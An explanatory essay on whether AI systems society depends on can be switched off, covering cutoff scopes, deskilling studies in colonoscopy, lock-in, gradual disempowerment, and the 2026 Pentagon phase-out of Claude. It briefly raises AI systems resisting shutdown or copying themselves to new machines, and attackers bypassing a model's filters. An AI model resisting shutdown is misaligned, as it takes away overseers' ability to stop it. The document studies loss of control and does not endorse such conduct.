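# Whether an AI system that society depends on can be switched off without worse harm than keeping it

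## What does it mean to switch off an AI system that society depends on?

An AI kill switch, or off switch, stops an AI system while it is running. Nicolas Papernot, who works on computer security at the University of Toronto, describes it in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) as the ability to interrupt the action of an AI agent, a program that can operate on its own. US lawmakers have proposed making such switches compulsory, but simple versions already exist. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut the power or the network connection. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff, such as unplugging a cable, "probably technically trivial".

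Living without an AI system is harder than building a switch to turn it off. Vermeer adds that operators have incentives not to use even a switch that is easy to build, because a shutdown weakens their competitive position and disrupts their operations. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort the alarms from its patients' monitors. Even if the tool's switch works perfectly, nurses will have hundreds of unsorted alarms to deal with a minute after it is used.

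That tool is an *embedded AI system*, meaning that other people have built their work around it, so removing it stops or degrades the work. *Dependence* is the harm the users would suffer if the system stopped now, given the alternatives they actually have ready. A firm may send a model a million requests a day and still depend on it very little, because a second model can take over within the hour. The *fallback* is whatever takes over, which may be an older model, another supplier's model, simpler software or people. People are a less reliable fallback than they look, because they can lose the ability to do a task that a machine has been doing for them, which is called *deskilling*. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a forum post about hospitals and power and water operators, describes how, if the tools go offline after clinicians have let their manual skills lapse, care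 slows down just when delay is most dangerous, and patients are harmed.

### From one user to every frontier model

"Switching off AI" can mean anything from closing one account to stopping every advanced model in the world. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do to a model that customers are already using. The narrower options include blocking one user or a group of users. The developer can also end one use and leave everything else running, for example by barring the model from high-stakes work or removing its ability to operate other software.

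Withdrawing a whole model version has a much wider effect. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complied by disabling both models for every customer and kept its other models available. A broader cutoff would disable all of one supplier's models at once.

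A cutoff can also act on the machines that run the system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches on chips and limits on the connections between chips among the controls a data centre could house. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, described to Hall a possible design in which each chip works only while it receives a message from the authorities every minute. To stop the chips, the authorities would stop sending the message. Controls on a whole data centre may also disrupt other work done there. In capital markets, for example, trading systems, settlement and market data may share infrastructure, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. Operators who have not mapped which services rely on which may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services not involved in the incident.

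The broadest cutoff stops all frontier models, the most capable ones that any company has. Vermeer thinks that acting on a global scale would be almost impossible. One reason is that a developer controls only the models it runs on its own machines. People who have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can keep running it. O'Brien and colleagues consider restrictions on such models largely unenforceable.

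*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that interventions with broader effects may cause more collateral disruption. It advises officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident and to find out who controls it, since that may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. It also notes that the layer at which someone intervenes does not determine how much stops. A network operator can block a single address or cut the links between thousands, and someone in charge of hardware can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

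The breadth of a shutdown is only a rough guide to its harm, though, because the harm depends on how heavily people rely on the part that stops. Withdrawing one small model that an ambulance service relies on could do more damage than closing a data centre whose work moves elsewhere within seconds.

A narrow shutdown does not always work either. *Deployment Corrections* describes two invented scenarios. In the first, people misuse a model through software that sends it a great many requests, and the developer caps requests for everyone except approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services. The cap barely affects the energy sector or ambulance services. In the second, attackers learn to defeat a model's filters, and it begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The developer considers exempting its approved customers again but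 decides to cut off everyone, because the attackers could break into the exempt accounts and continue using the model. Staff then hurry to move the safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators.

### Pauses, swaps and removals

The length of a shutdown matters as much as its scope. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish a moratorium, which keeps a model out of service until an independent review approves its return, from decommissioning, which can include destroying the model and its data. The June 2026 shutdown turned out to be temporary. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, but customers could not have known on the first day that this would happen. A firm that expects a model back next week will postpone some work, while one that expects never to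 get it back will start rebuilding. If the shutdown has no stated end, firms don't know which to do. Work that can't be postponed, such as monitoring patients in intensive care, needs a fallback in either case.

The two kinds of stop also differ in how hard they are to undo. A developer that has closed access can reopen it, but one that has deleted the weights would have to train the model again.

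The effect of switching off a system also depends on what replaces it. Customers who lost Fable 5 could turn to an older Anthropic model or to a competitor's, so they did not have to learn to work without AI. The Pentagon's move to drop Anthropic's Claude models was likewise a change of supplier. Such swaps can be costly, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if an organisation lost AI of every kind, because an organisation that swaps one model for another can keep its staff, software and division of labour arranged around AI.

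Moving users to another model removes the danger if the flaw is peculiar to the first model, but not if it comes from a method that every developer uses. O'Brien and colleagues write that a developer may have to pull earlier versions along with the current one when it cannot tell whether going back would solve the problem. In their rabies scenario, the authorities discuss whether other companies' models must be withdrawn too. A shared flaw is the hardest case for a society that depends on AI, because the most convenient fallback fails along with the system it was meant to replace.

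### Stopping now, stopping in stages, carrying on

*Immediate shutdown* ends all use of the system at once, without waiting for replacements. If it looks harmful, it has to be compared with two alternatives. One is *staged decommissioning*, which ends the system's uses one at a time over a set period while replacements come in. The other is to keep the system running.

An immediate shutdown does most of its harm in the first hours and days. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns of disruption to daily operations around the world, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that the effects in certain industries could include deaths or serious economic damage. Users are harmed first, but much of the harm passes through them to people who never chose the system, such as hospital patients or customers whose payments fail. The supplier loses revenue and reputation, and its customers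 may leave for a less careful competitor.

Staged decommissioning gives users time to switch, but they have to run the old and new arrangements side by side for a while, retrain staff and test the replacement. Everyone else remains exposed to the danger until the last use ends. That danger may not shrink in proportion to the number of uses. If attackers can reach a model through any account, closing nine accounts in ten may leave most of the risk in place.

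Keeping the system running spares its users the harm of losing it, but leaves everyone whom a failure could reach at risk, including people who get nothing from the system. The *hazard of keeping* is the chance per month that continued operation causes a serious loss, multiplied by the size of the loss. In a hypothetical case where the monthly chance of an accident that kills 50,000 people is one in ten thousand, the hazard is five expected deaths a month. Removing the system in stages over a year would then carry up to sixty expected deaths, assuming the hazard does not rise in the meantime. An AI system that resists being switched off adds to this hazard.

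The harm of keeping the system has to be weighed against the *disruption cost*, the total harm that removing it causes. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to worsen as more users adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses, so keeping the system for another year would make a later shutdown more harmful.

### An argument older than the computer

Writers worried about this long before AI systems existed. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a half-joking letter by the novelist Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler called for the destruction of every machine and wrote that if readers thought this impossible, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This test is too broad, since people cannot do without crops or clean water either, and few would call that servitude. Butler also considered only two options,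 destroying the machines at once or surrendering to them. He made a better point when he asked readers to imagine that all the animals in Great Britain died and that trade with other countries became impossible at the same moment. He expected a fearful loss of life. The loss of trade matters a good deal in this example because imports would have provided a fallback.

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and depend on a single Machine for air, light, food and conversation. Years before anything goes wrong, they abolish the respirators they need to visit the surface, because hardly anyone wants to go there. Each worker knows a small part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. When the music and the bath water deteriorate, people complain and then get used to it. Then the repair equipment itself needs repair. At the end, crowds in the tunnels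 shout for respirators that no longer exist. The Machine's failure is unplanned, but a deliberate shutdown would also have left people without a fallback.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a machine may work through its data faster than its operators can follow, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signals report the position of the limbs. The operators could stop the machine, and might well be glad to, but they lack the information that would prompt them to do it in time.

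Dependence became a central concern again in 2000, when Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). The essay reprints a passage that Joy found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage disturbed him before he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for people to make. Without any deliberate handover or seizure of power, people end up relying on the machines and are "so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide".

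Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in his reasoning. When Joy raised similar worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is odd reassurance, because Kaczynski describes people becoming trapped through exactly that process. He doesn't consider any attempt to stop the drift partway, or to keep a fallback working while the machines take on more. His argument gives a reason to expect dependence to grow, but no way to tell how much harm a shutdown would do at any given point.

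Dependence is also only one reason a system can be hard to switch off. A system may gain power faster than people can react, as Wiener feared, or do harm that nobody notices. Engineers give important systems spare copies and backup power so that no single failure can stop them. Some systems have physical or legal defences, and some can copy themselves to new machines. In all those cases, the difficulty is noticing the danger in time or getting the system to stop. Dependence instead makes it hard to cope once the system has stopped.

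### Why economists have something to offer

AI's record is too short to show how such difficulties develop. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that this was too soon for others to have built much on them. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks.

Economists have a much longer record of societies removing something that almost everyone's work relied on. Under *central planning*, the state decided what factories made, who received it and at what price. Over decades, managers, suppliers and workers adapted their skills and routines to the plan, much as an organisation adapts its staffing to an AI system. When communist governments fell or changed policy, some countries dismantled the plan quickly and others over many years, and economists have measured and disputed the results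 ever since. Their evidence is relevant to how much harm the disruption from a removal causes, but it cannot show how dangerous any given AI system is to keep.

The quick method, *shock therapy*, meant freeing prices and trade, cutting subsidies and starting privatisation within months. *Gradualism* meant replacing the planned economy piece by piece, with old and new arrangements running side by side. Much of the dispute is about *sequencing*, the order in which a government removes old parts and introduces new ones, because the next step may need a part that has already been removed.

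Economists use the word *hysteresis* for an effect that persists after its cause has gone, so that reversing a change does not restore the earlier state. A worker who loses a job in a slump may also lose skills and contacts, and stay out of work after the slump ends. Similarly, a hospital that switches off its alarm-sorting tool may be unable to go back to working as it did before, because the nurses who used to manage without the tool have retired.

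## How does dependence make an off switch harder to use?

Organisations usually become dependent on a machine without meaning to, by no longer paying for things it seems to have made unnecessary. When the machine stops, they find out what those things were for.

### The old way of working disappears

Running an old process beside a new one costs money, so managers have a reason to drop the old one once the new one works. Suppose an insurer used to employ 200 people to settle claims. An AI system now settles nine claims in ten, and 20 people handle the rest. If the system stops and those people work at the same pace as before, the insurer can settle only a tenth of its claims. Hiring another 180 people would take months, and only the 20 remaining staff, already overloaded, could train them. The paper forms may also be gone, along with the agency that sent extra staff in busy weeks.

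Some large firms already say that AI reduces the number of staff they need. Rohde (2026) collects examples from 2025 in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*. Amazon's chief executive said that AI would shrink its corporate workforce in the coming years, and Salesforce said that AI had reduced its need to hire engineers and customer service staff. Microsoft cut about 3% of its workforce, or 6,000 to 7,000 people, but described this as restructuring for a changing market. Rohde accepts that these cases do not prove that AI replaced workers one for one.

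Rohde argues that the danger arises when managers see an AI system produce plausible work, conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work, and hire fewer beginners. Routine work doesn't reveal how few people still understand the firm's systems, so the shortage goes unnoticed until something breaks. By then the firm also lacks the mid-career staff that the beginners it didn't hire would have become. Rohde assembles this argument from other people's findings, mostly about software, and does not measure how much of its ability to recover any firm has lost.

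The human workforce can start to shrink before the AI is good enough to replace it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when people expect a machine to take over a task and stop investing in the human ability to do it. A medical student who expects AI to read X-rays, for example, may choose another speciality. Hospitals then have fewer radiologists to fall back on, even if the AI turns out worse than the student expected.

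### People lose the skill

Keeping the staff may not be enough if they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who operate automated industrial processes. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, because they couldn't work out how to automate those jobs.

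Automation makes it harder for operators to monitor a system and to take over when it fails. People cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Their manual skills also fade without use, so even an operator with years of experience may be out of practice by the time the machine fails. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

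*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model, in which perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. It recommends regular "fire drills" in which people do the work themselves. The result follows from the model's assumptions about how people learn, so it still needs to be tested with real workers.

Colonoscopy provides such a check. During it, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared procedures done without the tool in the three months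 before its arrival with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before the doctors had the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. After they had it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures done on days when the tool was off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

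Something other than lost skill could explain the fall, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. The centres also became much busier, mainly because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, with and without AI. Hurried doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

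Even with the tool switched on, doctors in the study's second period found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which was below the rate before the tool arrived. Perhaps they had become less attentive and the tool only partly made up for it. But randomised trials have found that such tools raise detection, so the low figure could also mean that the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead question the trials, suggesting that the tools looked helpful partly because using AI had already weakened the skills of the doctors working without them.

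In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whereas the Polish researchers counted adenomas, so the two countries' rates are not directly comparable.

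| Study and doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the tool is removed. That would make a shutdown less harmful. However, the trial pooled all the procedures after the removal, so it could have missed worse performance in the first week. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

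*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so the evidence for rapid deskilling in medicine is weak so far. But the doctors in that study still guided the instrument and watched the screen themselves in every procedure. People who hand over a whole task get no such practice and may lose more skill.

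### Other systems come to rely on it

An AI system can also become a component of other software. Steve Newman's late 2023 Second Thoughts essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* imagines an engineer who has to switch off GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The engineer would have to stop ChatGPT and several interfaces that other companies' programs used to access the model. Microsoft ran its own copies, so it would have to act too. Both companies probably had experimental services using GPT-4, perhaps without a complete list of them. Customers, in turn, may not know that a program they bought sends requests to GPT-4.

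Fallbacks that are each likely to work can still be unreliable together. Suppose discharging a hospital patient requires ten programs that all use the same model, and each has a 95% chance of a working fallback if the model is switched off. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten programs keep working is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Each team could truthfully report that it was well prepared, yet the hospital would have about a 40% chance of being unable to discharge patients normally.

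Shared standards make it even harder for one organisation to stop using an AI system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the history of railway gauges to illustrate *lock-in*, which makes a choice hard to reverse once others have built on it. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. A railway with a different gauge can't run its trains on its neighbours' tracks, however good its design is. Similarly, a tax office that stops using an AI system may be unable to process the files that accountants' AI systems send it.

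### Fallbacks fail together

Many organisations can have the same fallback without knowing it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that if essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. In Newman's example, a firm that bought GPT-4 from OpenAI and kept Microsoft's version in reserve would have relied on the same model under both contracts.

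Even a fallback that uses a different model may run out of capacity. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of all requests and has to stop. Its rivals, which handled the other 40%, would need to handle two and a half times their usual load. Hospitals and banks would compete for the same computers, and without rules about priority, the capacity might go to whoever pays most. A firm that tested its switchover on an ordinary day would know only that it works when few others are switching.

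Competition between suppliers should make a shutdown less harmful, because customers can move to a rival, and rivals have an incentive to make the move easy. A firm with contracts for two independently developed models can lose one and carry on with the other. This is a good reason to expect a tolerable shutdown, except where the rival models share the flaw that prompted it.

Competition among the suppliers' customers can also make an off switch harder to use. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that hand more control to AI. Competition also discourages companies from keeping trained staff in reserve or a second supplier on standby, because a rival without them can charge less. Competition may therefore make firms more dependent on AI as a whole, even if it makes them less dependent on any one supplier.

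### The people in charge have reasons to wait

Someone still has to decide to use the switch. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, approach this decision with a method from safety engineering. It treats a system as a controller that sends commands and receives feedback, and looks for reasons why the controller might fail to send a command that safety requires. One reason is dependence, which they divide into four kinds:

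- Economic dependence: the organisation would lose revenue or its lead over competitors.
- Operational dependence: critical services would be disrupted.
- Political dependence: powerful investors would resist limits on their returns.
- Psychological dependence: decision-makers have staked their reputations on the system and find it hard to admit that it has a problem.

A working fallback would relieve operational dependence more than the other kinds listed here. Even if a hospital had enough trained nurses to manage without its AI, its director might still hesitate to switch off a system he had spent three years defending. The list comes from analysis, not from a count of real decisions, so it cannot show which kind of dependence matters most.

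Newman gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but people around the company pressured it into reversing the decision. The dismissal had put at risk a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and from which senior employees were about to receive multi-million-dollar payouts. Newman expects similar resistance to shutting down an AI system, because shareholders, staff and customers would know exactly what they were losing, while the benefit, a lower chance of an uncertain disaster, would be spread over everyone on Earth.

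A person who acts in time may also be unable to prove that acting was necessary. If NASA had delayed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, Newman writes, there would have been no explosion to show that launching in cold weather was dangerous. Waiting for a little more evidence seems reasonable each time, until it is too late to act. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it would have delayed the mission. By the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket.

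A reader of the essay replied that Newman had the story backwards. In the reader's account, the dismissal worked at first, and people assumed that Altman had done something bad. They turned against the board only when it failed to give a convincing reason, so a shutdown with a good reason behind it would hold. This is a fair criticism of the analogy. The analogy is also weak because ChatGPT kept running throughout, so the episode doesn't show how users would react to losing it. But the reader assumes that the people in charge will have convincing evidence in time, and with some dangers, nothing would convince everybody before an accident happened.

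People who profit from a system can also organise to defend it, much as some people who gained early from post-communist reforms later blocked the remaining ones. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" made up of AI companies, their employees, and the service and infrastructure firms that depend on them for income. Such a bloc need not be large if its members have money and stand to lose a great deal.

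### How much use is dependence?

Most figures on the spread of AI measure how much it is used. According to Rohde, Anthropic reported that AI had written about 90% of the code of Claude Code, its programming tool. At the Polish centres, doctors used AI in 734 of the 1,382 procedures (53%) in the second period. Neither number measures the harm that would follow if the AI stopped. For Claude Code, that harm would depend on how many of the engineers can still write and repair the program themselves, and how much slower they would be.

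The Norwegian trial comes closer to measuring dependence, because it records what happened when doctors lost the tool. The experienced doctors had used it in more than a thousand procedures but hardly depended on it. Their detection rate was 26.7% with it and 27.2% without it. The inexperienced doctors' rate fell from 39.5% to 36.3%, before any adjustment for differences between patients. If losing the tool caused the whole fall, these doctors would detect polyps in about three fewer patients per hundred procedures without it.

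In finance and government, too, the number of people who use an AI system can be a misleading guide to the harm of switching it off. If every official in a ministry uses a chatbot to draft letters, losing it would delay the letters a little. Another ministry might have only a dozen people working with AI, but use one model to decide every application for disability benefit. The first ministry has more users, but far more people would suffer if the second lost its system. Similarly, more people would suffer if a bank lost the only model it relies on to stop fraudulent payments than if a bank whose staff all summarise documents with AI lost that tool.

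Counting the people who supervise AI has a similar flaw. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that a person may stay formally "in the loop", with the authority to check or overrule a system, while losing the practical ability to do so. It proposes "governable dependence", meaning dependence that is visible to others, suits the person's role, and leaves them with the abilities they still need. On this view, a clerk can safely forget how to format a letter, but a doctor who has to take over when the AI fails must keep practising.

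### Does dependence feed on itself?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures reinforce one another. In their account, firms adopt AI because it is cheaper or better than people, and people's work loses economic value. Firms that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages, which gives them less reason to look after their citizens' interests. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it.

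Attempts to soften the effects of AI can make society more dependent on it. Kulveit and colleagues consider a state that taxes AI wealth and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. This protects them from poverty, but makes them dependent on the state at a time when the state needs them less. Switching off the AI would then cut the state's revenue and put those people's incomes at risk, even if they had never used the AI.

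Dependence could begin well before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first face competition from teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are efficient, important work may shift to them even when the AI distorts its human teammates' judgement.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the paper, presents such outcomes as much less likely (at a guess, ten times less) than a small group seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also argues that handing decisions to AI that shares human aims could be good, and raises the question of why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear.

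These are good reasons to doubt that dependence must end in a permanent loss of human control, but they are weaker reasons to think that a shutdown would be easy. Operators may still have to shut down a well-behaved AI system, for example because attackers have broken into it, and its users may have given up their fallbacks because it had behaved well until then. It is also harder to deal with problems as they appear if the first clear one comes after the trained staff have left.

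Whether people could act sooner depends partly on whether they can cooperate. Every insurer might prefer that all insurers keep a reserve of claims handlers, but none wants to be the only one paying for it. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors wrote that even AI representatives that served their owners faithfully might not solve such problems. The author was unsure, and thought the answer depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. A regulator could avoid the question by requiring every insurer to keep the reserve, unless the industry talked the regulator out of it.

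Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend but leave out feedback that would weaken it, though history suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In the 2020s, writers' unions have bargained and gone on strike for limits on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and labour protections, so they are unlikely to adopt AI at the same speed.

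The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Still, the objection weakens the claim that deep dependence is inevitable. Resistance can preserve jobs and skills that would serve as a fallback, and a country that adopts AI slowly may keep people who can help its neighbours. A union that keeps human staff in place before an AI system takes over makes a later shutdown easier. But once those staff have gone, the union's own members may be among those with most to lose from a shutdown, because their remaining jobs rely on the AI.

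## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn?

In 2026 the US military removed Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from its networks over about seven months. This is the best-documented staged withdrawal of an AI system so far. Several US civilian agencies stopped using the same models within days, so the two methods can be roughly compared. Most of the other cases were changes of supplier or short pauses, and none required a whole society to manage without AI.

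### Why the Pentagon gave up Claude

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department insisted on using it for "all lawful purposes". After talks broke down, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately on 27 February 2026. But he gave the Defense Department and other agencies that used the products "at various levels" six months to stop, as Ma reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026). On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which extended the ban to military contractors.

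The dispute was about contract terms rather than a malfunction, so a slow removal was easier to accept than it would be for a model that had started to do harm. The case helps show how much disruption a withdrawal causes, but it shows little about how officials would act if each extra month might bring a disaster.

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown's CSET, explains in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software, turned large amounts of information into readable intelligence, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. If it had stopped overnight, analysts would have worked more slowly, but weapons would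 still have worked.

Even so, Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used many prompts and workflows that people had written with Claude Code. Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times.

### A deadline that moved by a month

News reports give different dates for the end of the phase-out because the Pentagon changed the deadline twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) draws on the memos themselves:

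| Order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August |
| Pentagon memo, 6 March | 2 September |
| Pentagon memo, 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory memo to its contractors, 9 July | 1 September |

The first Pentagon memo, which CBS News described in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, gave commanders 180 days to remove the technology. A second, almost identical memo restarted the 180-day period but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

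A court case may explain the change. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, paused the government's ban but put her order on hold for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Those seven days ended on 2 April, the date on the new memo. If the Pentagon rewrote the memo because of the ruling, the lawsuit gave Claude's military users about four more weeks.

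The Pentagon could carry on because it had also designated Anthropic a risk under a second law, and only an appeals court in Washington could review that designation. The court never suspended the designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, four days before the final deadline (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after the April memo. The research laboratory's memo to contractors came another seven weeks later and asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all a month after that. Some contractors had received earlier notice, but one who first heard in July had 54 days to remove the products.

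Contractors also had to find out where they used Claude. Breaking Defense points out that subcontracting between software companies can hide this. People carrying out an emergency order to shut down a model would face the same problem and might have only hours to solve it.

### What removing it involved

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take out one model and install another. The slow work was removing each of the old model's connections separately and getting security approval for the replacement to run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

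Some staff went back to older tools while they waited. One official told Reuters that people were searching large datasets by hand, in programs such as Microsoft Excel, for information that Claude used to find. This shows that people could still do at least some of the work without Claude. The official called the change wasteful, but nobody appears to have published how much longer the searches took or what the analysts missed.

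Staff who had built their own AI agents to sift data faced losing them. Kahn also worried about people who kept using AI. They had learned through trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look. With a new model, they might check for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the new model's. If she is right, a swap is riskiest just after the new system goes live, when everyone may believe the disruption is over.

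The military kept using Claude after Trump's order. The war with Iran began the next day, 28 February, and *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays a CBS News report that the Pentagon was using Claude in it. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CBS that the department relied on the model to summarise documents and improve logistics. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

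The March memo also allowed exemptions beyond the six months. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the activity had to be critical to national security operations, with "no viable alternative", and that the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Such exemptions are a sensible way to limit disruption, but they keep a system running longest in the work where a failure could matter most. They would therefore be a poor rule for a model that was itself dangerous.

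### Waiting for a reversal

Some people deliberately delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

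Each office can reasonably delay, even when this slows the whole removal. Suppose rebuilding a workflow takes 1,000 hours, and its owner thinks there is a 40% chance that the government will lift the ban before the deadline. Waiting then saves 400 hours on average, provided the work can still be finished in time. But if every office waits, they will all need the same engineers and security reviewers in the last few weeks.

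Civilian agencies that expected a reversal were right. After Judge Lin's ruling, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, said in a statement that it had returned Anthropic's products to its catalogue and its own chat service. By May, agencies were testing Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model, as Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Military users who waited kept Claude for a few more weeks before losing it.

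An official who removed Claude in the first week did work that a court soon made unnecessary, and was worse off than a colleague who did nothing. People are likely to remember this the next time a government orders them to give up an AI system.

### How long the last tenth took

Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that on 10 September Michael told reporters "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. But BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report, had already given the same figure on 26 August. Either the removal had nearly stalled or 90% was a loose estimate. It is also unclear whether officials were counting systems, users or tasks, so the remaining tenth could have included some of the most important work.

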